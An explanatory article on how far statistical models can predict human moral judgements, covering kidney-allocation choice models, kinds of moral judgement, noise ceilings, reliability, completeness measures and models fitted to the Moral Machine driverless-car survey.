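# How Far Human Moral Judgement Can Be Predicted

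## What is predicted when a model predicts a moral judgement

Researchers use statistical models to predict which acts people will call right, wrong or permissible, and which of two options they will call better. Psychologists build these models to learn which facts affect people's judgements, and computer scientists build them to give automated systems priorities that the people affected would share. No model predicts every answer correctly, and the differences between answers that a model fails to predict are its unexplained variation. The amount of unexplained variation, and how much it matters, depends on what the model is supposed to predict.

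Take two patients who both need a kidney when there is only one to give. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between pairs of fictional patients like these. In one version of the task each patient came with four facts: the decades of life the transplant would add, the number of dependent children, the daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis, and past serious crimes. A model of these choices receives the eight numbers and returns a patient. One common form subtracts patient B's numbers from patient A's, multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results:

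$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = w_1 d_{\text{life}} + w_2 d_{\text{children}} + w_3 d_{\text{drinks}} + w_4 d_{\text{crimes}}$$

P(A) is the probability that the person picks A, and each d is one of the differences. In an invented example, suppose a person's weights are 1 per decade of life gained, 0.8 per child, −0.15 per daily drink and −0.5 per serious crime. Patient A would gain two decades, has no children, had two drinks a day and has no criminal record. Patient B would gain one decade, has one child, did not drink and committed one serious crime. The weighted differences sum to 1 − 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.4, which converts to a probability of about 0.60 for A. To elicit the weights, researchers ask people to judge a series of cases and use software to find the weights that best reproduce their answers.

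### What counts as a moral judgement

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that an act or choice is right, wrong, permissible or better than another. A scenario is the short description of a situation that the person judges. The wording of the question determines whether a scenario calls for a moral judgement. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants who *should* get a kidney, and deliberately not whom they would give it to. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, distinguish moral decisions about what to do, judgements of whether an action is right, and inferences about somebody's character. A man who gives a kidney to a stranger has made a decision. His neighbour judges that he did the right thing, and may infer that he is kind. On this scheme, hypocrisy is a gap between a person's decisions and their judgements of others.

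Much of the research on moral judgement uses sacrificial dilemmas, scenarios in which some people can be saved only by harming or killing others. In the best-known one, the trolley dilemma, a train is about to kill five people and a bystander could switch it to a track where it will kill one. The bystander must choose whether to act, whereas in the kidney case someone will receive the organ either way and the choice is who. A model fitted to one kind of scenario therefore cannot be assumed to predict judgements about the other.

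Researchers also ask for different verdicts and call them all moral judgements. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological literature, Malle (2021) collected their questions: how bad a behaviour is, whether it is acceptable, whether the agent should do it, and how much blame the agent deserves. He sorts them into four kinds.

| Kind | Typical answers | Usual object | Information it draws on |
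|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | bad, negative | anything, accidents included | the behaviour and its outcome |
| Norm judgement | permissible, forbidden, obligatory | an intentional action not yet performed | the action |
| Wrongness judgement | morally wrong, immoral | an intentional action already performed | the action and the agent's mental states |
| Blame judgement | degrees of blame | a person, for an intentional act or for an accident and its outcome | outcome, causation, intention, reasons, and whether the agent could have prevented it |

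People can judge the same event differently depending on which kind of moral judgement they are asked to make. Malle's example is a father who hurts his daughter while pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. Hurting a child is normally wrong, but this is not, even though the pain is as bad as any other. A model given only "a father hurts his daughter" can't take into account that he is removing spines, which is the fact it needs to predict the wrongness judgement. Predicting blame requires still more information. If a driver hits a cyclist in fog, it hardly makes sense to ask whether the collision was permissible, but people can readily say how much blame the driver deserves, and their answer will depend on whether she could have slowed down.

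The form of the answer also varies, since blame comes in degrees, while Malle argues that people mostly treat permissibility as a matter of yes or no. The distinctions between kinds of judgement are not always clear, and he concedes that the evidence on whether people distinguish "impermissible" from "wrong" is mixed. Still, he thinks the variety of questions prevents researchers from applying findings from one study to the next, and a model's success on one question likewise should not be assumed to extend to another. The kidney question is closest to the norm judgements because it asks in advance what should happen, so predicting the answers well is not yet evidence that a model can predict blame.

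### The group, the spread and the single answer

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, explain their method with an imaginary survey of 100 people and three patients. In it 63 people prefer patient a to b, 72 prefer a to c, and 58 prefer b to c. Their method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each patient one score p and sets the probability that a randomly chosen respondent prefers patient i to patient j at

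$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Scores of 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40 come out of the fit, and they return probabilities of 0.64, 0.71 and 0.59. The small misses are unavoidable, because only the ratios between scores matter, and two free ratios cannot match three percentages exactly. (The weighted sum above is the same model, with each patient's score built up from features.)

This predicts the average judgement in a group, either the mean rating or the share choosing an option. The 0.64 does not describe any particular respondent. In one population, 64 of every 100 people might always pick patient a, while the other 36 always pick b. In another, each person might waver, picking a on about 64 occasions out of 100. Surveys of the two populations would look alike and yield the same scores. But anyone trying to predict one person's answer could always be right in the first population if they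 knew which option that person always picks, while in the second nobody could expect to be right more than 64 times in 100. The ceiling, meaning the best score any model could reach with a given set of inputs, is therefore lower in the second population.

*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* uses smoking to show the mistake of applying a group statistic to each person. If 20% of a population smokes, it doesn't follow that everyone smokes for 20% of their life. A group finding can be safely applied to individuals only if everybody follows the same rules and those rules stay fixed over time, a condition known as ergodicity. People who disagree on principle follow different rules, so they don't meet this condition.

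The average may not even describe a typical member of the group. If half the respondents care only about children and the other half only about years of life, the fitted weights describe someone who cares moderately about both, which none of the respondents do. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* notes that an average is a poor guide to most individuals when a group falls into two or three clusters. A bigger sample doesn't help either. It averages out random errors, as *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data* explains, and so gives a better estimate for the population. But some of those errors are one person's lapses and changes of mind, and a model of that person's answers has to account for them.

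Another target of prediction is how much judgements vary within a group. For a yes-or-no question, the share of yes answers determines this spread, but researchers lose that information if they keep only the majority verdict. An act that 55 people in 100 call acceptable then gets the same label as an act that 95 call acceptable. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) keep the full set of answers for each dilemma. They put the same dilemma repeatedly to a language model (an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions asked in words) and measure the difference between its share of "acceptable" answers and the human share. With a rating scale, even the average can hide the spread. A mean of 4 on a seven-point scale could come from a group in which everyone answered 4 or from one split evenly between 1 and 7.

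Losing the spread has practical consequences. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that an allocation algorithm that uses one score per type of patient will always favour the higher-scoring type. It would do so even if 64 people held that preference and 36 rejected it.

An individual judgement is the answer one person gives on one occasion. To predict such judgements, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model, with its own weights, to each participant. Success at predicting the group average is weak evidence of how well such a model will do.

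### Where the unexplained variation comes from

Sometimes the model lacks a feature that people used. Freedman and colleagues first asked participants which attributes a kidney policy should consider, then built their patient descriptions from the three most popular categories, represented by age, drinking and a history of skin cancer. They left out dependants, criminal record and contribution to society, which participants had also named. Respondents in the main survey were not told about these attributes, but they could still guess about the patients. One reader may assume that a 30-year-old has small children, and another may take five drinks a day as a sign that the new kidney will fail. Malle warns that people routinely infer things about a story that its writer neither mentioned nor intended, and a model with only three inputs leaves those inferences out.

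A model can also have the right features but the wrong functional form. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes people who consider only whether a patient has any dependants, not how many. For them, a second dependant adds nothing to the first. A weighted sum gives each dependant the same weight, so the fitted weight is too small for the first and too large for the second. This error remains even with unlimited data from a perfectly consistent person. Other people tally, counting how many features favour each patient and ignoring by how much. Cousins and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage model. A learned rule first edits each feature, for instance by cutting it off at a threshold or dropping it, and the edit may depend on the patient's other features. A fixed rule then combines the edited features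 into a choice.

Differences between people also cause prediction errors when a model uses the same weights for everyone. Fitting a separate model to each person removes this source of error, but leaves far fewer answers to estimate each set of weights from.

Finally, one person may answer the same question differently on different days. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who one day wants medical resources spread equally across hospitals and the next day wants them to go wherever they will treat the most patients, though nothing relevant has changed. The doctor may have had a change of mind or a passing mood, or may have responded to something in the surroundings that nobody tracked. A survey that asks each question only once cannot detect this, so Boerstler and colleagues asked the same people some questions repeatedly over two weeks.

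These causes can't be sharply separated. If a researcher records the doctor's mood and finds that it predicts the answers, what looked like inconsistency turns out to be the effect of a feature missing from the data. Noise is variation that no recorded feature of the scenario, the person or the occasion accounts for, so its size depends partly on how much researchers record.

Models usually allow for the remainder without explaining it. Yu and colleagues describe a model of choices between money for oneself and electric shocks for somebody else. It computes a value for the more harmful option, then converts that value into a probability using a curve whose steepness is estimated from the data. A steep curve means that the person almost always takes the option with the higher value, and a flat one means that their choices are close to random. In the kidney formula, the overall size of the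 weights sets the steepness, so doubling all four raises the probability for patient A from 0.60 to 0.69. But a missing feature and a wavering respondent can both flatten the curve, and its steepness alone does not show which is responsible.

### Predicting a verdict and getting it right

None of this settles whether patient A ought to get the kidney. A perfect model of pupils' exam answers would predict the wrong answers as well as the right ones, and a perfect model of moral judgements would likewise reproduce any prejudice or carelessness in them. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend their weights for a real kidney exchange, and want doctors, patients, donors and others to be involved before anyone sets such weights for actual use. They also caution against reading scores as measures of worth. In their imaginary survey, b scores 0.57 and a scores 1.00. These scores reflect how often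 people choose a, and do not mean that saving b is 57% as important as saving a.

Freedman and colleagues relate their method to work that treats voting as a way to estimate an underlying truth, with each vote as an imperfect signal of it. If moral questions have right answers, and people lean towards them and err independently, then the majority view is evidence about what is right. Each of these conditions is disputable, and a model's predictive accuracy doesn't support any of them.

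Saying that a model "approximates" moral judgement can mean that its outputs are close to people's verdicts, or that it reaches them in a similar way. For comparison, Boerstler and colleagues use an artificial decision-maker who works down a list. The kidney goes to the patient with more dependants. If they are equal, it goes to the one who drank less, then to the one with fewer crimes, and then to the one with more life to gain. Every feature in this task has three levels. A weighted sum with weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 per level agrees with the list on all 6,561 possible pairs, because a one-level difference in any feature outweighs all the features below it combined. The two methods can disagree outside this range. Suppose patient A has one child and a history of eight drinks a day, while patient B has neither and is otherwise the same. The list picks A, who has more dependants. Eight drinks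 are four levels above none, so the sum gives A 27 − 36 = −9 relative to B and picks B.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that most tests of language models look only at output. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on how to test such systems, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A system shows moral performance when it produces morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence when those outputs rest on morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the danger of confusing the two a facsimile problem, because a system may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

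Competence in May's sense is a stricter standard than the fidelity Cousins and colleagues seek. They want a model to follow the rules people actually use, including shortcuts. If someone decides by tallying points for each patient, a faithful model would give one point for "more years of life", whether the difference was one year or twenty.

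## The best score any model could reach

Whether 70% accuracy is good depends on the highest accuracy possible. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success for predicting stock movements from past prices, but very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth. Past prices give little information about a stock's next movement, whereas the masses and positions of the sun and planets are enough to predict an orbit closely. To evaluate a model of moral judgements, researchers therefore have to estimate the best score any model could reach, as well as measure the model's own score.

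### Ceilings for choices

Take a dilemma with two options, where 70 people in 100 choose A. A model that receives only the text of the dilemma has no way to tell one respondent from another. If it always predicts A, it is right 70% of the time. Predicting A for a random 70% of respondents, to match the real proportions, would do worse, because it would be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. For a choice that people make with probability p, the best possible accuracy is

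$$\max(p,\ 1-p)$$

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, states the same limit as an error rate. No model's error rate can be lower than one minus the share of people who chose the most popular answer, which with two options is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The accuracy ceiling for a survey is the average of the ceilings for its scenarios. If 95%, 70% and 55% of people choose the more popular option in three dilemmas, the ceiling is about 73%. The ceiling is higher when people agree more about the dilemmas, so raw accuracies from two surveys are not comparable.

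The ceiling also depends on what counts as a correct answer. The 73% applies when the model has to match a randomly chosen respondent. A model scored against the majority verdict could get all three dilemmas right, even the one where 45% of people disagree with the majority. A model can also be scored on how close its probability for the majority verdict comes to the share of people who gave that verdict. The best possible answer for the contested dilemma is then 0.55.

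### Disagreement and indecision look the same in a single answer

The two populations of kidney respondents described earlier, one with fixed preferences and one that wavers, differ most when the answers split evenly. Knowing who is answering then raises the ceiling from 50% to 100% in the first population but leaves it at 50% in the second, where each person is equally likely to give either answer. Most real populations presumably fall in between, and the last two rows of this table give invented examples.

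| Population | Ceiling, dilemma only | Ceiling, dilemma and person | People who answer the same way twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half choose A nine times in ten, half choose B nine times in ten | 50% | 90% | 82% |
| 64% have a fixed answer (evenly split), 36% toss a coin | 50% | 82% | 82% |

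A survey that asks each person once finds 50% for A in all four populations. Even a million respondents would not distinguish the populations, because the survey doesn't measure how the same person would answer if asked again.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) treats the general problem as one of coins with unknown biases. If someone flips every coin twice and the four possible sequences come up about equally often, the coins must all be fair. A coin that lands heads with probability p gives two heads with probability p². When p averages one half across the coins, p² averages one quarter only if every coin is fair, and it averages more if the coins differ. In the first population in the table, half the people would answer A twice and nobody would switch.

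Two answers per person are enough to show that people differ, but they may not be enough to determine the ceiling. The last two populations give the same results as each other when researchers ask each person two or three times. They differ only once a fourth answer is added, when 32.8% of people in one population and 34.3% in the other would choose A all four times. Yet their ceilings are 90% and 82%. According to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019), when there are many coins and only a few tosses of each, the error in the recovered spread of biases shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of tosses, and no estimation method can improve on that rate. Recruiting more people is therefore a poor substitute for asking the same people again.

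Researchers can get part of the same information by asking each person about several similar cases. In one experiment in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, participants judged a man's action in six versions of a story that differed only in one number. Of these participants, 55% called the action acceptable every time and 18% called it unacceptable every time. If everyone had answered at random, only about 3% would have given six identical answers. The other 27% gave mixed answers, but these weren't random either, as acceptability fell mainly at the number where the harm began. If each person had judged only one version, the researchers would have seen the average fall at that point, but not that about a quarter of the participants accounted for the fall. Someone whose answer changes between similar cases may be following a rule, so researchers can measure inconsistency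 only by repeating exactly the same question.

### Ceilings for ratings

For answers on a scale, researchers split up the variance, which is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. A rating of how wrong an act is can be written as a sum:

$$\text{rating} = \text{overall mean} + \text{scenario} + \text{person} + \text{person-by-scenario} + \text{occasion}$$

If the parts are independent of each other, their variances add up to the total. The shares in this example are invented.

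| Part | What it contains | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | nearly everyone rates a beating as worse than a white lie | 30% |
| Person | one respondent gives harsher ratings to everything | 10% |
| Person-by-scenario | one respondent is unusually harsh about lying in particular | 25% |
| Occasion | the same respondent rates the same lie 5 on Monday and 3 on Friday | 35% |

A model that receives only the scenario can explain at most 30% of the variance. The limit rises to 40% if the model also receives each person's average rating, and to 65% if it has learned each person's particular views. A model can't explain the remaining 35% without a record of what changed between Monday and Friday.

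*Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* uses a four-part split of this kind to measure how far listeners agree about which voices are attractive. The last two parts can be separated only if each participant rates each item twice, as *Warm, lively, rough?* explains for ratings of artworks. The repeat shows how well people agree with themselves, and not only with each other. With single ratings the last two parts merge into one, worth 60% in this example, which is the same difficulty as with the coin-tossers. The researcher could then say only that the ceiling for a personal model lies between 40% (if the whole 60% came from the occasion) and 100% (if it all came from people's stable views).

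The person part is hard to interpret even with repeated ratings, because someone who rates everything as very wrong may have strict standards or may just prefer the top end of the scale. *Warm, lively, rough?* describes two indices of how much of the stable variation is private to the individual. In the invented example, the index that leaves out the person part is 25/55 = 45%, and the one that includes it is 35/65 = 54%.

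The occasion part can be divided further. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, people rated pictures in two sessions, and the analysis allowed for shifts between sessions in the whole group's ratings, in one person's ratings, and in the ratings of one picture. The moral equivalents would be a general change in strictness, one person's bad mood, and a case that looks worse to everybody after a news story. A model could predict some of these shifts given the right information, so the occasion part isn't entirely noise.

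Researchers have to measure how much disagreement comes from stable differences between people for each kind of judgement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a similar split to data labels. In its case study, most of the disagreement came from stable tendencies of particular annotators, and little looked random. A researcher who treated all of that disagreement as noise would have greatly underestimated the best score a personal model could reach.

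### Reliability and averaging

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of measurements that reflects a stable signal. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, treats each observed score as a true score plus an error unrelated to it. As *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) notes, observed scores then correlate with true scores at the square root of the reliability. A perfect model outputs the true scores, so this is also the highest correlation it can reach:

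$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance} + \text{error variance}}}$$

In the invented example, a model that predicts single ratings from the scenario alone faces a reliability of 0.30 and a ceiling of about 0.55. Averaging changes this a great deal. If k different people rate each scenario and the researcher takes the mean, the error variance falls to one kth of its size while the signal stays as it was. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean, where r is the reliability of a single rating:

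$$\text{reliability of the mean} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

| Raters per scenario | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The raters are just as inconsistent, and disagree with each other just as much, in the last row as in the first. Averaging has removed their personal views along with their lapses, so a model that reaches 0.96 on the means may still get no higher than 0.55 on individual ratings. Real ratings of the beauty of photographs show a similar gap. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a reliability of 0.976 for the mean ratings, but an average correlation of only about 0.40 between different participants' ratings. Averaging many ratings by the same person would shrink only the occasion part and leave that person's views in place.

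A perfect model of the average rating can also predict it better than a typical human can. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes two standards. The first is the correlation between a single rater and the mean of the others, which measures how well an ordinary person matches the consensus. With a single-rating reliability of 0.30 and 29 other raters, this correlation is about 0.53. The second is the highest correlation a model could reach if it had none of an individual rater's quirks, which is 0.96 when it predicts the mean of 30 raters. "Human-level" performance is therefore far below the ceiling in this case, and a model can exceed it without understanding anything that people miss.

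However, *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender* sets the limit on the correlation too low by using the reliability itself. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, cite earlier work on this confusion, which found that reliability limits the share of variance explained (the square of the correlation). For means of 30 ratings, the mistake lowers the ceiling only slightly, from 0.96 to 0.93. For single ratings, it would lower the ceiling from 0.55 to 0.30, and an ordinary model would appear to exceed the maximum possible score.

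The square-root rule assumes that the errors are independent of the true scores and of each other, that the raters share the same true scores, and that the model's output is free of noise. If a model gives different outputs when it is retrained from scratch, *Non-identifiability of Explanations* multiplies the human reliability by the model's before taking the square root. A model with a reliability of 0.80 would then have a ceiling of about 0.86 on the means of 30 raters.

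### Completeness

Once there is a ceiling, a researcher can ask how much of the possible improvement a model has achieved. Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced a measure of this, completeness, in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017). Fudenberg joined them for the later versions, including the final one, *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022). The formula is

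$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{model} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the score of a naive rule such as guessing at random. In the survey of three dilemmas, the baseline is 50% and the ceiling is 73.3%, so a model with 70% accuracy is 86% complete. The formula also works with errors in place of scores.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied it to an experiment in which 179 students stated the smallest certain payment they would accept instead of each of 50 lotteries. Predicting that students would state each lottery's expected value gave an average squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a model with four adjustable numbers in which people weigh gains, losses and probabilities unevenly, reduced the error to 67.38. To find the lowest error any model could reach, the researchers used a lookup table that predicted, for each lottery, the average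 answer in other data. Its error was 65.58. The theory therefore achieved (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 95% of the possible improvement, although almost two thirds of the original error remained.

The third test gave nearly the opposite result. People tried to produce sequences of heads and tails that looked random, and the models had to predict the eighth toss from the first seven. The baseline error was 0.25, the better of two published models reached 0.2492, and the lookup table reached 0.2441. No model could have predicted these tosses well, but the better published model had found only 14% of the pattern that was there. A better formula could hardly help in the lottery experiment, where researchers would need new information about the people or the lotteries, but in the coin experiment they could still learn more from the seven tosses they already had.

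For moral judgements, completeness is a more useful measure than raw accuracy, but it is easy to read too much into it. It depends on the choice of scenarios. One model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another, where one option was much better than the rest against a random opponent. Completeness also depends on the baseline, since a weaker naive rule makes every model look more complete. A very flexible model could come close to the ceiling on almost any data, real or artificial, without capturing anything specific to human judgement. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which tests how well a model can fit artificial data. High completeness is more impressive in a model that fits such data badly.

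### A new input can raise the ceiling

Every ceiling so far depends on the model's inputs. If respondents split evenly between options A and B on a dilemma, the ceiling is 50% for a model given only the dilemma. Suppose the model is also given whether each respondent is a parent, and 80% of parents choose A while 80% of the others choose B. The ceiling is then 80%, even though the answers are the same. An additional input can never lower the true ceiling, because the best model can ignore it.

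Fudenberg and colleagues show this with the lotteries. They sorted participants into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, then built a separate lookup table for each group. The lowest achievable error fell from 65.58 to 55.45. Prospect theory, fitted separately to each group, had an error of 57.14. This is below the lowest achievable error in the ungrouped analysis because the model used each participant's group, information that the first table did not include. The comparison is approximate because the grouped test used only some of the participants and lotteries.

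Researchers can also use lookup tables to measure how much a particular feature improves prediction. In the coin experiment, a table based only on the number of heads so far achieved 59% of the full table's improvement, and one based only on the fourth to seventh tosses achieved 36%. A researcher could do the same for moral scenarios by building one table from the number of lives at stake and another from the full description, then comparing them to see how much the other details add.

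A statement such as "40% of moral judgement is unpredictable" therefore has no meaning unless we know what information the model received. But adding inputs has a practical limit. If a researcher records so much detail that every answer has its own row, the table reproduces all the recorded answers perfectly but can't predict a new one.

### Why estimated ceilings can be too high or too low

Researchers have to estimate the ceiling from a limited number of answers, and whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the method. Suppose 70% of people would choose A, so the true ceiling is 70%, and three people have answered. Scoring the majority answer against those same three answers gives 79% on average, because a small sample is often more unanimous than the population. Scoring it against new people's answers gives 61% on average, because the majority of three is sometimes B.

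Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) acknowledge in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* that they calculated the upper bound for a mass survey of driverless-car dilemmas from the same answers it was meant to predict, which can make the bound too high. Fudenberg and colleagues tested their lookup tables on new answers, but a table built from too little data can make the bound too low. Their table's error was 69.47 with a tenth of the lottery data and 65.58 with all of it. With a tenth of the coin sequences, the error was 0.2592, worse than the naive guess.

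When there are too few answers per scenario to build a table, some researchers use the score of a flexible machine-learning model to estimate the ceiling. The same three psychologists did this in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019). The model's score can't exceed the true ceiling, but it may be lower, since a better model may exist.

Inoshita measured how much the estimated ceiling depends on the method, using short texts that had each been labelled for emotion by about three annotators. With seven emotion categories, estimates of the lowest possible error rate ranged from 0.258 to 0.391 depending on the estimator, which means an accuracy ceiling between 61% and 74%. Estimates of the share of one classifier's errors that no model could have avoided ranged from 0.38 to 1.03. A share above 1 is impossible, because it would mean the classifier made fewer errors than the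 minimum. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable. Many moral surveys also have only a few answers per scenario, so their estimated ceilings may be just as unreliable.

Errors that respondents share make the estimated ceiling too high. Maier and colleagues showed that the usual estimators for brain recordings count shared noise as signal, and their mathematics also applies to ratings. If everyone reads a mild case straight after a horrifying one, they may all judge it more leniently, and the estimate will include this leniency as if it were a property of the case. Memory can have a similar effect when researchers repeat a question, because people who remember calling an act wrong may simply say so again. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* found that memory made little difference to beauty ratings, but warns that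 it may matter in other tasks.

A ceiling estimated by pooling different people is too low for a model meant to predict individuals. Maier and colleagues show that the correlation between one participant and the average of the others stays below the true limit for that participant, however many others there are, because the average leaves out whatever is stable but particular to that participant. In the invented ratings example, agreement with other people suggests a limit of 0.55, while a model given each person's own views could reach √0.65, or about 0.81.

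Whether careless answers should lower the ceiling depends on what the model is meant to predict. Inoshita argues that a ceiling is too low if it counts annotators' slips as real ambiguity in the text. That is right if the model should predict what people think on reflection. But if it should predict the next answer they actually give, it cannot predict the slips, so they should lower the ceiling.

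A single estimate of the ceiling can be too high or too low, so some researchers report a range. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) computes an upper bound by fitting the most flexible possible model to all the data, and a lower bound by predicting each participant from the others. When only a lower bound is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting both the raw score and the score divided by that bound. For example, a model with a correlation of 0.45 and a ceiling of at least 0.55 has reached between 45% and 82% of the highest possible correlation.

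## Models fitted to mass surveys of moral dilemmas

The Moral Machine, a website built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks visitors what a driverless car with failed brakes should do when it is bound to kill someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. This is enough data to fit both simple and complicated models and estimate how far each is from the ceiling on predictive accuracy.

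A typical visitor judges 13 scenarios. In each one the car can stay in its lane and kill one group, or swerve and kill another. The groups are made up of twenty kinds of character, including a girl, an old man, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. Pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal, and in some scenarios one of the groups is inside the car. Visitors judge what the car *should* do, so their answers are norm judgements, like answers to the kidney question.

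### A value for each side

This is the mass survey that Agrawal and colleagues analysed in 2019. They used 15,226,477 answers to scenarios in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their main model gives each side a value:

$$v_{\text{side}} = \sum_i u_i n_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

Here n is the number of characters of each kind on that side, and u is the utility of one such character. Each f is 1 if a rule applies to the side and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the strength of the rule. There are two rules, a penalty if saving the side requires the car to swerve and a penalty if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. A curve then turns the two values into a probability:

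$$P(\text{save left}) = \frac{e^{v_{\text{left}}}}{e^{v_{\text{left}}} + e^{v_{\text{right}}}}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two values, as in the kidney model. Suppose the car is heading for a man who is crossing illegally, and could swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. With invented utilities of 0.7 for the man and 0.1 for the cat, and penalties of 0.9 for crossing illegally and 0.3 for swerving, saving the man is worth 0.7 − 0.9 − 0.3 = −0.5, and saving the cat is worth 0.1. The model predicts that about 35% of people would save the man.

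Agrawal and colleagues also fitted a model with only the rules, one with only the utilities, and a neural network, which can learn complicated combinations of its inputs. They trained each model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. Completeness here is the share of the possible improvement over guessing (50% accuracy) that a model achieves.

| Model | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
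| Rules only | 63.0% | 43% |
| Utilities only | 71.9% | 72% |
| Hybrid (utilities and two rules) | 75.6% | 84% |
| Final interpretable model | 76.8% | 88% |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 88% |
| Estimated upper bound | 80.4% | 100% |

Most of the predictable pattern comes from who is on each side. In an earlier analysis of 12,478,340 answers by Agrawal and colleagues, a model that gave every character the same weight, so that a girl counted the same as an old man, reached only 57.1% accuracy. Giving each of the twenty characters a separate utility raised accuracy to 73.2%.

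The hybrid model has 22 weights. The final interpretable model has nearly 200 more, and the network has over three thousand parameters, yet each improves on the hybrid by only 1.2 percentage points. In the earlier analysis, the simple models did well on samples the size of a large laboratory experiment, and the network overtook them only above about 100,000 answers.

The completeness figures depend on how the models are scored. One alternative to accuracy is how often a model gives a higher probability of "left" to a random case where the respondent saved the left side than to a random case where the respondent saved the right. By this measure, the hybrid is 81% complete and the network is 85% complete.

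The network is much better at predicting average judgements than individual ones. When Agrawal and colleagues plotted the share of people choosing each option against the network's prediction, the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.003 and an intercept of 0.001, so the predictions had almost no overall tendency to be too high, too low or too extreme. The network still gets nearly a quarter of individual answers wrong.

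### Looking for errors with a second model

The usual way to improve a model is to look at its largest errors and work out what it is missing. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this fails in a very large dataset, because many of the largest errors are flukes in the data. If f is the true share of people choosing an option in a dilemma, y the observed share and g the simple model's prediction, then on average

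$$(y - g)^2 = (f - g)^2 + \text{noise variance}$$

The more dilemmas a survey includes, the larger its largest chance errors tend to be. If 100 people answer a dilemma on which the population is evenly split, the observed share choosing one option will typically miss 50% by about 5 points. Among 10,000 such dilemmas, the largest miss will be about 20 points. A researcher who starts with the biggest discrepancies will therefore spend a lot of time trying to explain results that are due to chance.

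Their alternative, scientific regret minimization, compares the simple model with the neural network instead of with the raw answers. Because the network learns from millions of answers to similar dilemmas, a fluke in one of them hardly affects its prediction. Where the two models disagree, there is probably a pattern that the simple model could have captured. The researcher looks for what those dilemmas have in common, adds it to the simple model as a new rule, and repeats the process until the two models perform about equally well.

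The largest discrepancy between the hybrid model and the data shows why they prefer this. It came from a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill the people. The hybrid model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, with equal numbers of people and animals and no crossing signal, in which only 11.3% to 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the people. They concluded that the data for the first dilemma were noisy and that the simple model should not be changed to fit them.

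That conclusion is reasonable, but chance disagreement among 649 people can't produce that result. If the true share were 17%, sampling error would be about 1.5 points, and the observed share is more than 80 points higher. A recording fault or automated answering is more likely. The supplementary tables include another such dilemma, with 1,124 answers, where the observed share is 0.000 and the network predicted 44%. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which reuses the Moral Machine data, screens out bots and keeps only respondents who gave 100 to 500 answers.

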